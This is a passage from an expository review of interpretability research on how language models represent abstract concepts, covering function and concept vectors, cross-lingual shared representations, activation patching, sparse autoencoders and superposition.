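A simple readout could produce a wider range of responses from the scattered arrangement than from the aligned one, because only in the scattered arrangement can a straight line separate "France, open" and "Japan, multiple-choice" from the other two points. At the other extreme, a network could put both French points in one place and both Japanese points in another, which would make the representation perfectly invariant to format but lose the format information. The aligned arrangement keeps both variables and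 lets a decoder read each one regardless of the other.

Bernardi and colleagues tested this on two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. One of two hidden contexts determined the right action and whether it earned a reward, and the context switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Just after an image appeared, a decoder could read the context from one of those parts, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, with about 90% accuracy. Its cross-condition generalisation was at chance, however, as in the scattered arrangement. Before the image appeared, decoders for context generalised across conditions in all three areas.

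Cross-condition generalisation for the context was also lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, whereas ordinary decoding did not change significantly. In the two prefrontal areas, however, ordinary decoding fell by nearly as much on average (by 0.063 and 0.053, compared with 0.069 and 0.065) and its estimates were much noisier, which weakens the contrast between the two measures.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

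A prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" gives a language model a task through examples. The model has to infer that each pair consists of opposites and then find the opposite of "clean". Todd and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads carries information about such tasks. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a function vector. Adding the function vector for antonyms to the activations for "fast:" can make the model write "slow" without any examples.

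Researchers find the attention heads by activation patching. They pair the example words with wrong answers ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →"), replace one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. If the vector built from these heads' outputs represented the relation "opposite of", it should be much the same however the question is asked.

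Opiełka and colleagues tested this in 2025 on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The function vectors for open questions grouped by relation, so those for antonyms resembled one another and differed from those for categories ("table → furniture"). The vectors for multiple-choice questions resembled one another whatever the relation and were nearly at right angles to those for open questions.

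The team then ranked the heads by invariance instead of by their effect on the answer. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and how well that similarity correlated with whether the two prompts involved the same relation. They called the summed output of the top three heads a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, so they were more invariant than function vectors, but not perfectly invariant.

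A concept vector could match the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. For example, the model may have recognised that the prompt asked for an antonym but failed to find the right one. The concept vector therefore represents more than the answer the model is about to give.

The search found nothing comparable for "previous" and "next". In some prompts, the answer was the next item in a familiar list, such as the day after Monday. In others, it was the letter or word directly after an asterisk. No head's correlation with these concepts exceeded 0.16, while the best head for verbal relations such as antonym reached 0.75. The larger model still answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the asterisk questions correctly, so it could do well without a shared representation of this kind.

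Opiełka and colleagues link the missing representation to failures on letter puzzles, in which "abc" becomes "abd" and the model has to change "ghi" in the same way. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% when two letters were out of order, and 0% when ten were. This fits a model that has memorised sequences without learning a general concept of "next". However, the search could detect only linear representations. The 35% accuracy on the normal alphabet also suggests that the model had trouble with the puzzle itself.

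Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extended the work to seven relations and added two Qwen 2.5 models. In each of the four models, at most four heads were among both the 20 with the largest effect on the answer and the 20 most invariant. To compare the effects of the two kinds of vector, they mixed antonym pairs with English-to-French translations in one prompt and ended it with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added antonym vectors taken from prompts in different formats. The table shows the token whose probability rose most, and the rise in percentage points.

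| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vectors carried over the format of their source prompts, while the concept vectors mostly carried the relation. Concept vectors taken from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym when the prompt was in Spanish. The model took the relation from the vector and the language from the prompt, which is a small case of recombination.

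But concept vectors have little effect unless the prompt already contains the relation. When the team patched head outputs from one format into another, the five heads with the largest effects included function heads but never any of the top five concept heads. Copying the output of the best function head from multiple-choice prompts into spoiled open questions in English raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 23 percentage points. Function vectors must therefore contain something that works across formats. The vectors as a whole are nearly at right angles, but they can still share a small component for the relation if their components for the format are much larger.

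Concept vectors clearly carry information about the relation, and adding them can change an answer, but there is less evidence that answers normally depend on them. A model's most invariant representation may therefore not be the one that contributes most to its answers. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and the function heads apply it, or that the concept heads may be a backup.

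### A hidden rule that reverses

Concept vectors concern relations that the model could have learned in training. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied a variable that models have to discover from the prompt. Their task resembles the monkey experiment. On each trial, a person or model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chooses "left" or "right". A correct choice earns $25 or $5, depending on the word and the context, and a wrong one earns nothing. After 15 to 32 trials, the context switches without warning, which reverses the correct response to every word.

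After the switch, someone who has learned each word separately will get all four wrong and have to relearn them one at a time, while someone who has understood that there are two contexts can reverse all four responses after one mistake. The crucial trial is therefore the first appearance of a different word after the switch. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on these trials was significantly above chance.

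The study tested 11 open-weight Llama and Qwen base models, which had not been further trained to follow instructions, in 30 sessions each. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Only 16.2% of their sessions showed inference, and larger models showed it more often. Four proprietary models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than the open-weight models, and people did better still. In sessions that showed inference, accuracy after the first mistake recovered to more than 90% for people and about 80% for models.

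However, the comparison favours people, because the researchers excluded the 17 of 58 human participants whose overall accuracy was below 80%. To be included, a model's session only had to be significantly above chance on the trials just before each switch.

The task comes from *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024). The team worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They recorded more than 3,000 neurons in 17 patients, according to their own account, *The shape of our thoughts*. When patients made the inference, the hippocampus represented the context in an abstract format, but the other brain areas did not.

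Zeng and Wang looked for the same geometry in the open-weight models. They trained a decoder on two of the nonsense words to tell the two contexts apart, then tested it on the other two. It was right 85.0% of the time in sessions with inference and 75.4% in sessions without. The parallelism score was also higher in sessions with inference, at 0.495 compared with 0.407. A decoder could identify the nonsense word almost perfectly in both kinds of session, so the difference was specific to the context. The difference was clearest in the upper third of the layers, where the decoder's accuracy on new words was 91.6% with inference and 81.4% without.

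These are differences of degree, since even sessions without inference had a context representation that transferred fairly well to new words. The geometry alone therefore did not produce the right behaviour. The analysis also pools sessions from all the models, and larger models made the inference more often, so some of the difference could come from model size. Within the sessions that showed inference, the context geometry was weaker on trials the model got wrong, which partly answers this concern.

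In one of two training experiments on causation, Zeng and Wang trained the models to predict responses and outcomes in sessions that used different nonsense words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the parallelism score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638, although the training did not reward parallel directions. The geometry became more abstract as inference improved, but this does not show which caused the other.

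In the other experiment, the models were trained only to make the differences between contexts, between responses and between outcomes point in consistent directions, not to predict text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%. Applying this training to the upper layers improved accuracy on the crucial trial by about 21 percentage points, while applying it to the lower layers had little effect. This is better evidence that this geometry helps. But the training grouped trials by their true context and correct response, so it also gave the models information about the task. Repeating it with shuffled labels would help separate the effect of consistent directions from that of the added information.

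### Rule patterns in the middle layers

If a model builds abstract representations out of words, they should be easier to find in later layers than in the first. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where this happens, using patterns of repeated words. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. The team made sequences for six such patterns from two vocabularies with no words in common. Each prompt had two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third.

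A linear probe was trained to identify the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, using prompts from one vocabulary, and then tested on the other. This is a test of cross-condition generalisation, which a probe that had learned only particular words would fail. In Qwen3-8B, the probe did best in the middle layers. In roughly the same layers, the activations for the two vocabularies were most alike, and a second probe was worse at identifying the last word of the prompt. Results were broadly similar in four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

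There is probably no single layer at which a model's representations become abstract. Zeng and Wang found the clearest context geometry in the upper third of the layers, while Opiełka and colleagues (2025) found the concept heads in the early-to-middle layers. The tasks differ, and a context that determines whether to write "left" or "right" may need to be represented close to the output.

The probes and similarity measures provide correlational evidence. Zhang and colleagues obtained causal evidence by removing parts of the network. Skipping a middle layer generally changed the computations of later layers more than skipping an outer one did. They also removed attention heads from Gemma 3 and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the heads that combined information most with other heads, according to a statistical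 measure, and fell less when they removed heads at random.

These interventions show that the middle layers, and the heads that combine information, matter for later computation and for solving maths problems. They do not show that the model uses its representation of ABBA, because the team did not use the word patterns to choose the heads or measure how removing the heads affects the model's ability to complete those patterns. A direct test would give the model examples of ABBA followed by "cat dog dog", replace the state for ABBA with the state for ABBB, and check whether the predicted next word changes from "cat" to "dog".

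## Whether different languages share one concept

"Dog", the French "chien" and the Japanese "inu" mean the same thing but have little spelling or sound in common. If a model uses the same internal state for all three, that state can't be tied to a single word form. Comparing translations is therefore a strong test of whether a representation stays the same when the wording changes.

A model could translate correctly without representing a concept that its languages share. It could instead link words directly, "dog" to "chien" and "chien" to "inu". For ten languages, it would need links for 90 ordered pairs, whereas a model with shared concepts would need only ten mappings from words to concepts and ten from concepts to words. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces this simpler arrangement.

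### English words in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked inside Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One kind of prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" (flower) for the model to translate. They read the vector at the last position with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer's output as if it were the final layer's. They used words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could compare the probabilities of "花" and "flower" directly.

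In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens gave almost uniform probabilities up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70 it favoured "flower", although neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English. It favoured the Chinese word only in the last ten layers. Fill-in-the-blank questions gave a similar pattern, but when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of Chinese and English rose together.

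This could mean that the model works in English, turning "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花". Or its middle layers may represent a concept that belongs to no language, with English words lying closest to it because most of the training text was English. Wendler and colleagues prefer the second reading, partly because the logit lens detects only the part of a vector that points towards output tokens. By their measure, this part was small and roughly constant until layer 70, then grew as Chinese replaced English. The middle layers could therefore hold a lot of information besides an English word, though the measure doesn't identify that information.

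The lens may also favour English for reasons unrelated to meaning, because tokens that are very frequent in training might get high scores from almost any middle-layer vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found a similar bias when they used the lens to look for semantic roles in Llama 3. The word "agent" almost always scored highest, even where the right role was "recipient". The right role came first only after they subtracted each word's average score. A general preference for English tokens could explain why "flower" beats "花", though not why "fleur" produces "flower" rather than "lemon". So the lens is better evidence that the middle layers represent the meaning than that they represent it in English.

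Results from models with other training data also support the second reading. Wu and colleagues found that the lens decoded the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, into Chinese even when the input was English. In BLOOM, which had a more balanced mix of languages, no language dominated, and the closest token was usually a symbol with no clear meaning. Yet BLOOM's middle layers gave an English sentence and its Chinese translation more similar vectors than they gave unrelated sentences, so the two languages seem to share something other than English.

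Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend the first reading. They had four models write whole sentences. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) appeared in the middle layers before the French words did. Grammatical words such as "du" did not appear in English first. This English step was most common in Gemma 2 27B and least common in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

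Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals, using vectors computed from sentences in different languages. English vectors worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that if the models' representation space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

That doesn't follow if the vectors differ in quality. A steering vector is an estimate of a concept's direction, here from about ten sentences per word, and a model that has seen far more English may give a cleaner estimate from English sentences. Wu and colleagues, who steered the sentiment of Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese text, found English trigger words about as effective as Spanish or Chinese ones. (Researchers have since changed a model's answer in Chinese by swapping concepts that they had identified by English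 words.)

One of Schut and colleagues' own results fits a shared space rather well. They suppose that the vectors for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch each consist of a fact and a language:

h(English) = h_Ottawa + h_English

h(Dutch) = h_Ottawa + h_Dutch

If so, any weighted average of the two still contains all of h_Ottawa, and only the language part changes. When they fed such averages to the models, accuracy stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, though the models tended to answer in English. Researchers in this dispute agree that there is a bias towards English, but it remains open whether a concept can be separated from the language of the input.

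### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* by activation patching in the 32-layer Llama 2. They used 200 pairs of prompts, each prompt beginning with five worked examples. For example, a source prompt has the model translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt has it translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time.

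| Layer patched | Typical answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon (target) | Chinese (target) |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon (target) | Italian (source) |
| 17–31 | libro | book (source) | Italian (source) |

Before layer 12, the vector at the last position contains neither the output language nor the concept, so replacing it makes no difference. From layer 12, the vector determines the output language, but later layers still get the concept from the position of the French word. Replacing the vector therefore changes only the language, and the answer is "lemon" in Italian. By layer 17, the vector also contains the concept, so the patch replaces both. The model determines the output language before the concept in this task, but Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order in factual recall.

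Patching layers 12 to 16 changes the language without changing the concept. To change the concept but not the language, the team replaced the vectors at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upwards. The model then answered with the Chinese word for "book" if the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. Later patches failed because the prompt's last position already contained the concept "lemon".

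These results are compatible with two hypotheses. The model may represent the concept and its language independently, in which case it needs one procedure per output language to turn the concept into a word. Or the concept may always be tied to its language, in which case the patch would have carried a specifically German "book" and the model would have used a procedure for translating German into Chinese.

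To decide between them, the researchers averaged the vectors for "book" over five source prompts, in which the word appeared in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each vector is the sum of a concept part c and a language part lᵢ, the average is

(1/5) · Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/5) · Σ lᵢ

Averaging the model's states over prompts in different languages raised the probability of the right Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages did not, so the gain came from mixing languages. The average keeps the concept and mixes only the languages. If concept and language were entangled, the average would be a mixture of five different states, which no procedure for a particular pair of languages is built to handle, and translation should have got worse. The same improvement appeared in five other models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

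One weakness is that Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so the average included the state for the Chinese word itself. The team avoided this in another experiment by averaging vectors from source prompts that involved no English, then inserting them into a prompt that asked for a definition in English. The resulting definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those from an ordinary prompt, or closer.

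For the simple words tested, the evidence favours concept representations that are independent of language. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts peculiar to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The averaging result is also consistent with finer shades of meaning that depend on the language, as long as the shared part is enough to pick out the right word.

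### When the shared space appears

A model might first learn separate concepts for each language and merge them later. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 26 copies of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages, saved at different points in its training. In one example, the prompt asks the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, and a patch for "mill" makes it write "moulin", the French word for "mill". The team averaged the patch over languages other than the two in the target prompt, which removes the weakness in the earlier experiment. They also required the whole word to be right, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

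From early in training, patched translations for most language pairs were about as accurate as the model's ordinary translations of the same words, or more accurate. States averaged over many languages also behaved much like states from English alone. Körner and colleagues conclude that separate concept spaces for each language do not form long before the shared one.

Languages differ in how well they connect to this space. Patching helped most when the output was English, which made up half of the text in the first phase of training. It helped less for Chinese (3–4% of the text) and least for Russian (2–3%). The input language mattered less than in ordinary translation, as expected if the patch skips the step from input word to concept. In the last tenth of training, the developers used texts translated among many languages instead of mainly to and from English. Ordinary translation then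 improved, particularly for less common languages such as Estonian and Finnish.

Körner and colleagues also had native speakers check the answers, which showed that some of the apparent gains came from changes in the model's behaviour rather than in its ability to translate. For example, the French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without a patch, the model wrote "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney". With the patch, it wrote "attorney", so the score rose because the model picked a different sense of the word. A patch also raised the score by making the model translate the French "tour" as "tower" instead of copying it.

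This weakens the claim that averaging improves translation, but it does little to weaken the case for shared concepts and may even strengthen it. Few other languages use one word for both lawyers and avocados, so if an average across languages represents a meaning, it should lose that ambiguity, and it did. Many of the remaining mistakes were also close to the right answer, such as a synonym's plural or a broader term. Patching was less reliable for rare words, and for the rarest ones in French and Spanish it did worse than ordinary translation. The study covers only nouns, although partial checks on two larger models gave similar results.

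### Shared grammar

Languages may share representations of grammatical categories as well as nouns. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied number, gender, tense and other categories in 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, on Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each category and language, they also trained a probe on the middle layer and found the 32 features that most affected the probe's output.

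Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Llama 3 learned mostly from English, but English nouns have no grammatical gender, so this feature is hard to explain as an English word standing in for a foreign one.

Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them cut it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. To check that the models use such features too, Brinkmann and colleagues changed them while the models translated, and the grammar of the output changed as intended. The amount of overlap between languages is less certain, because the autoencoders learned from mostly English text and may have missed features that only other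 languages use.

### Models that each learned one language

In a multilingual model, languages could share concepts because the model learned them together, with one set of parameters and some translated text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) removed that explanation by comparing models each trained on a single language. Most were from the Goldfish family, small networks with the same design but different vocabularies, parameters and training texts. In the main comparison, the non-English training texts contained at most 0.1% English.

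Two such models can't have identical internal states, because each network arranges its activations in its own way. They can still have the same geometry, with France as far from Japan in one as in the other. The team tested for this by looking for a rotation W that turns one model's vectors X for a set of sentences into the other's vectors Y for the translations:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖², with WᵀW = I

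The condition on W allows only rotations and reflections, so W preserves all distances and angles. For sentences not used to find W, the rotated vector was closest to the correct translation's vector 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. More flexible mappings did worse on this test.

The researchers then took the English model's vector for a country from a sentence about its capital, rotated it, and patched it into another model as it processed a sentence about a different country. In the German model, this raised the probability of the first country's capital in 85% of cases. Patching with the German model's own vector did so in 98% of cases, and patching with random vectors in about half. Across five languages, the rotated vectors raised the probability in 66–85% of cases.

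Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the prediction, but their score counts any rise in the right capital's probability, even if the model would still write something else. They also chose the starting layer for each language partly by how well the patch worked there, which inflates the figures. With a fixed starting layer, the rotated English vectors still beat random ones on all seven kinds of fact tested in German, and the difference was clear on four.

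Unrotated vectors did worse than chance. But *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* (2026) reports that in the same family of models, patching without any learned mapping steered predictions towards the right meanings, most strongly in the early and middle layers. This conflict is unresolved, though differences in the task or the scoring may explain it.

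The rotation comes from translated sentences, so human translators supplied the information about which sentences correspond. But a rigid rotation could not work this well unless the models had already organised their vectors in similar ways. The similarity was greater for related languages, such as English and German, than for Chinese and Arabic, so the common structure probably reflects grammar as well as the world that the texts describe. This common structure would also help to explain why EuroLLM's shared space appears so early. If each language on its own leads to a similar arrangement of concepts, a model that learns several languages can use one arrangement for all of them.

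### Arithmetic, code and images

Wu and colleagues extend the claim beyond human languages. They propose that a language model's middle layers place inputs with the same meaning close together, whatever form the inputs take. They call this the semantic hub hypothesis, after a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from separate areas for sight, hearing and so on.

For arithmetic, they found that "5+3" and "five plus three" had similar vectors in Llama 3. They then intervened on sums such as "4=1+3" by adding, at the plus sign, the difference between the states for "two" and "three", taken from sums written in English words. At the most effective intervention strength, the models continued with "2+1" in more than 90% of cases, giving "4=1+2+1". The models therefore used the inserted number and also added what was needed to keep the equation true.

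The evidence from code is more mixed. After a comma in a Python list, the logit lens showed the English word "and" in Llama 2's middle layers, as though the model were continuing a list in prose. "And" scored higher than "or" and "not", but it is also more common than either, so the objection about frequent tokens applies here. An intervention on Python's "range" function gives better evidence. The function can take just an end point or both a start and an end. Adding the direction for the English word "start" and subtracting the one for "end" made Llama 2 supply both in up to 67% of 159 cases where the original code had only the end.

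Wu and colleagues showed the model Chameleon a picture with two colours and replaced its internal states for one of them with a vector built from the English word for a third. At the best layers, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one correctly in more than 80% of 48 cases. A vector that merely pushed the model to say the new word would probably have spoiled its answer for the other colour too. This suggests that English words can stand in for the states that represent colours in an image, though such states are usually not closest to the matching English word. In LLaVA, another model that accepts images, the token closest to the internal state for a patch of plain colour was the right colour word only a little over 20% of the time, even at the best layer.

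## What form a concept takes: directions, curved shapes or neurons

Averaging a model's activations for a word across several languages isolates a shared concept only if each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part. Linear probes, steering and ablation rely on similar assumptions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a general form of these assumptions, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present.

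h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is a vector of length one in the direction of concept i, and aᵢ is the strength of that concept. Projecting h onto the direction gives the strength:

aᵢ ≈ vᵢ · h

This reading is exact if the directions of all the other concepts present are at right angles to vᵢ. Otherwise, those concepts add to the reading or subtract from it.

The hypothesis grew out of work on word vectors, which older and simpler networks learned while predicting words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig showed in 2013 that adding and subtracting these vectors can give meaningful results. In the best-known example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector closer to "queen" than to any other word, excluding the three in the sum. This makes sense if "king" is roughly royalty plus maleness, because the sum then replaces maleness with femaleness and keeps royalty. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues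 (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, also cite a later result from a large language model, in which strengthening the component for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model keep bringing up the bridge.

### More concepts than dimensions

Vectors with 4,096 entries can point in at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss most countries, chemicals and film stars probably has to represent more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap. This does little harm as long as few of the overlapping concepts are present at once.

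Suppose a network represents three countries in two dimensions, with France as (1, 0), Japan as (−0.5, 0.87) and Italy as (−0.5, −0.87), so that the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The table shows the activation for each of several inputs and its projection onto each direction.

| Countries present | Activation | France | Japan | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
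| Japan | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| France and Japan | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Later layers can identify a single country perfectly if they ignore negative readings. With two countries present, each reading is half as strong as it should be, and with three the signals cancel out. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference is much weaker, though it can still cause errors, as it did in the taxi model.

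In this example the first entry of the activation is 1 for France and −0.5 for both Japan and Italy. Someone who studied that entry alone would find that it responds to several different things, which researchers call polysemanticity. To recover the separate concepts, they train a sparse autoencoder, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for grammar:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

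The encoder turns the activation h into a list of feature strengths z, usually much longer than h, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. The decoder then builds an approximation ĥ from the features, whose directions are the columns of W_d. In the standard loss shown here, the first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises the use of many features, with λ setting the balance. (Some versions instead fix the number of active features.)

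The second term can also produce misleading features. In the example, the correct description of "France and Japan" uses two features at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a spare feature could point it in the direction (0.5, 0.87) and describe the same activation with a penalty of λ. If the two countries often appear together in the training text, the loss therefore favours a "France and Japan" feature, whether or not the network treats the pair as a unit.

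Sparse autoencoders also lose information. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with a leading autoencoder's approximation usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A feature that makes sense to people also may not be something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

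Another difficulty is that the loss does not define a concept. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from a definition instead. They treat a concept as a hidden variable behind the text, such as its tense or topic, and prove that under certain conditions

f(x) ≈ A · log p(z | x) + b

where f(x) is the vector that the unembedding receives for a text x, and log p(z | x) lists the log-probability of every value of every concept, given that text. A and b are constant. On this account the vector still mixes concepts linearly, but the quantity it mixes is how probable each concept is. One of the conditions is that the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts, which suits the tense of a sentence better than an ambiguous word. The proof also concerns the end of the network, so it doesn't settle what form concepts take in the middle layers.

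### Concepts on curves

A single direction suits a concept that can be present to a greater or lesser degree, but some concepts belong to sets with a different structure, such as the days of the week, which form a cycle. If a network moved from each day to the next by adding a fixed vector s, seven steps from Monday would lead to Monday + 7s. That is Monday again only if s is zero, so adding a fixed vector cannot work. If the days lie on a circle, a rotation of about 51 degrees takes each one to the next. Opiełka and colleagues' linear search for a concept of "next" might have missed a representation of this kind.

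Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, looked for concepts without assuming that they are directions. They recorded the activations of nine models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, at 100,000 token positions. They compressed each layer's activations to 50 dimensions with a method designed to preserve which points are neighbours, then searched for dense clusters. They treated each cluster as a concept, whatever its shape, and let tokens belong to it to varying degrees.

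To compare two layers or models, they check whether both group the same tokens together:

alignment = 1 − average of |s_P(i, j) − s_Q(i, j)|

Here s_P(i, j) and s_Q(i, j) measure how similar the cluster memberships of tokens i and j are in the first and second sets of clusters, and the average is over all pairs of tokens. Neighbouring layers should be the most alike. By this score, a layer's alignment with its closest neighbour was on average 2.5 standard deviations above its mean alignment with other layers, compared with 1.3 for a common linear measure, so the clusters show differences between layers that are less clear with the linear measure.

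A language model labelled the clusters. Clusters defined only by grammar or word form remained common through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two thirds of Qwen3-8B's. In later layers, more clusters combined grammar with meaning. In both models, more than 90% of the clusters related only to the current token, and the rest related to both the current and the next token.

The study found less sharing between languages than the patching experiments did. For English sentences and their Mandarin translations, the overlap in clusters averaged 0.245 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.196 for mismatched sentences. The figures were 0.176 and 0.152 for Llama, and almost equal for GPT-2, which learned mainly from English. The difference between translations and mismatched sentences was also largest in early layers. But clustering compares whole activations, so if "dog" and its Mandarin equivalent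 share a concept part but differ in a larger language part, they may fall into separate clusters even though a single direction would pick out what they share.

The method also leaves out many tokens, since a median of only 45% belonged to any cluster. A cluster can be curved, but it can also be a compact round cloud of points. Specht and colleagues did not intervene on the clusters to test whether the models use them. The results give good reason to compare models by more than linear measures, but they are weaker evidence that most concepts are curved.

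### How context moves a concept

The word "lemon" does not have the same activation in every sentence. If context simply added its own direction, it would move every word in the same way. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this in 23 models from six families. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that asked for a category, sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge. The displacement of a word w is

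φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the activation at the word, τ is one of the five prompts and τ₀ is the neutral one.

The words moved in different directions and by different amounts, and the main direction of variation accounted for only 7–15% of the variance. But the movements also had much in common. They typically deviated from their average direction by about 38 to 50 degrees (root mean square), while unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees away. A single steering vector can therefore capture much of a prompt's effect but miss the part specific to each word, which fits Hu and colleagues' description of steering as a useful approximation.

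The part it misses follows a pattern. Concrete words varied less in direction than abstract ones (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 in the four models reported in detail), and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (−0.22 to −0.32). Models also share some of this pattern. To predict how "lemon" moves in one model, the team averaged the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that moved like "lemon" in a second model. The predictions were significantly better than chance. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had movements more like those of Qwen2.5-32B, the highest scorer in the set, though better training data could explain both the scores and the similarity.

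This is a problem for the idea that a concept is one fixed point, but less of a problem for the linear hypothesis. If activations are sums of features, a prompt about sensory properties should add yellow and sour to "lemon" and loud to "thunder", so each word should move in its own way, and similar words should move similarly. According to Hu and colleagues, the relations between concepts are what stays stable, which would also help explain why a rotation could match models that had each learned a different language.

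### The case for neurons

Directions and clusters both have to be found with extra tools. The network already comes with units of its own. Each entry in the longer list of numbers inside a feed-forward part is a neuron. After the nonlinear function, neuron j contributes its activation nⱼ times a fixed vector wⱼ, which is its column of the second matrix:

m = Σ nⱼwⱼ

If individual neurons stood for concepts, nobody would need a sparse autoencoder to find them.

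Early evidence suggested that individual neurons often don't represent single concepts. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer language model for how easy they were to interpret, and the median score was 0 out of 14. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, from the same year, found that early layers used combinations of neurons to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to particular contexts. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders did.

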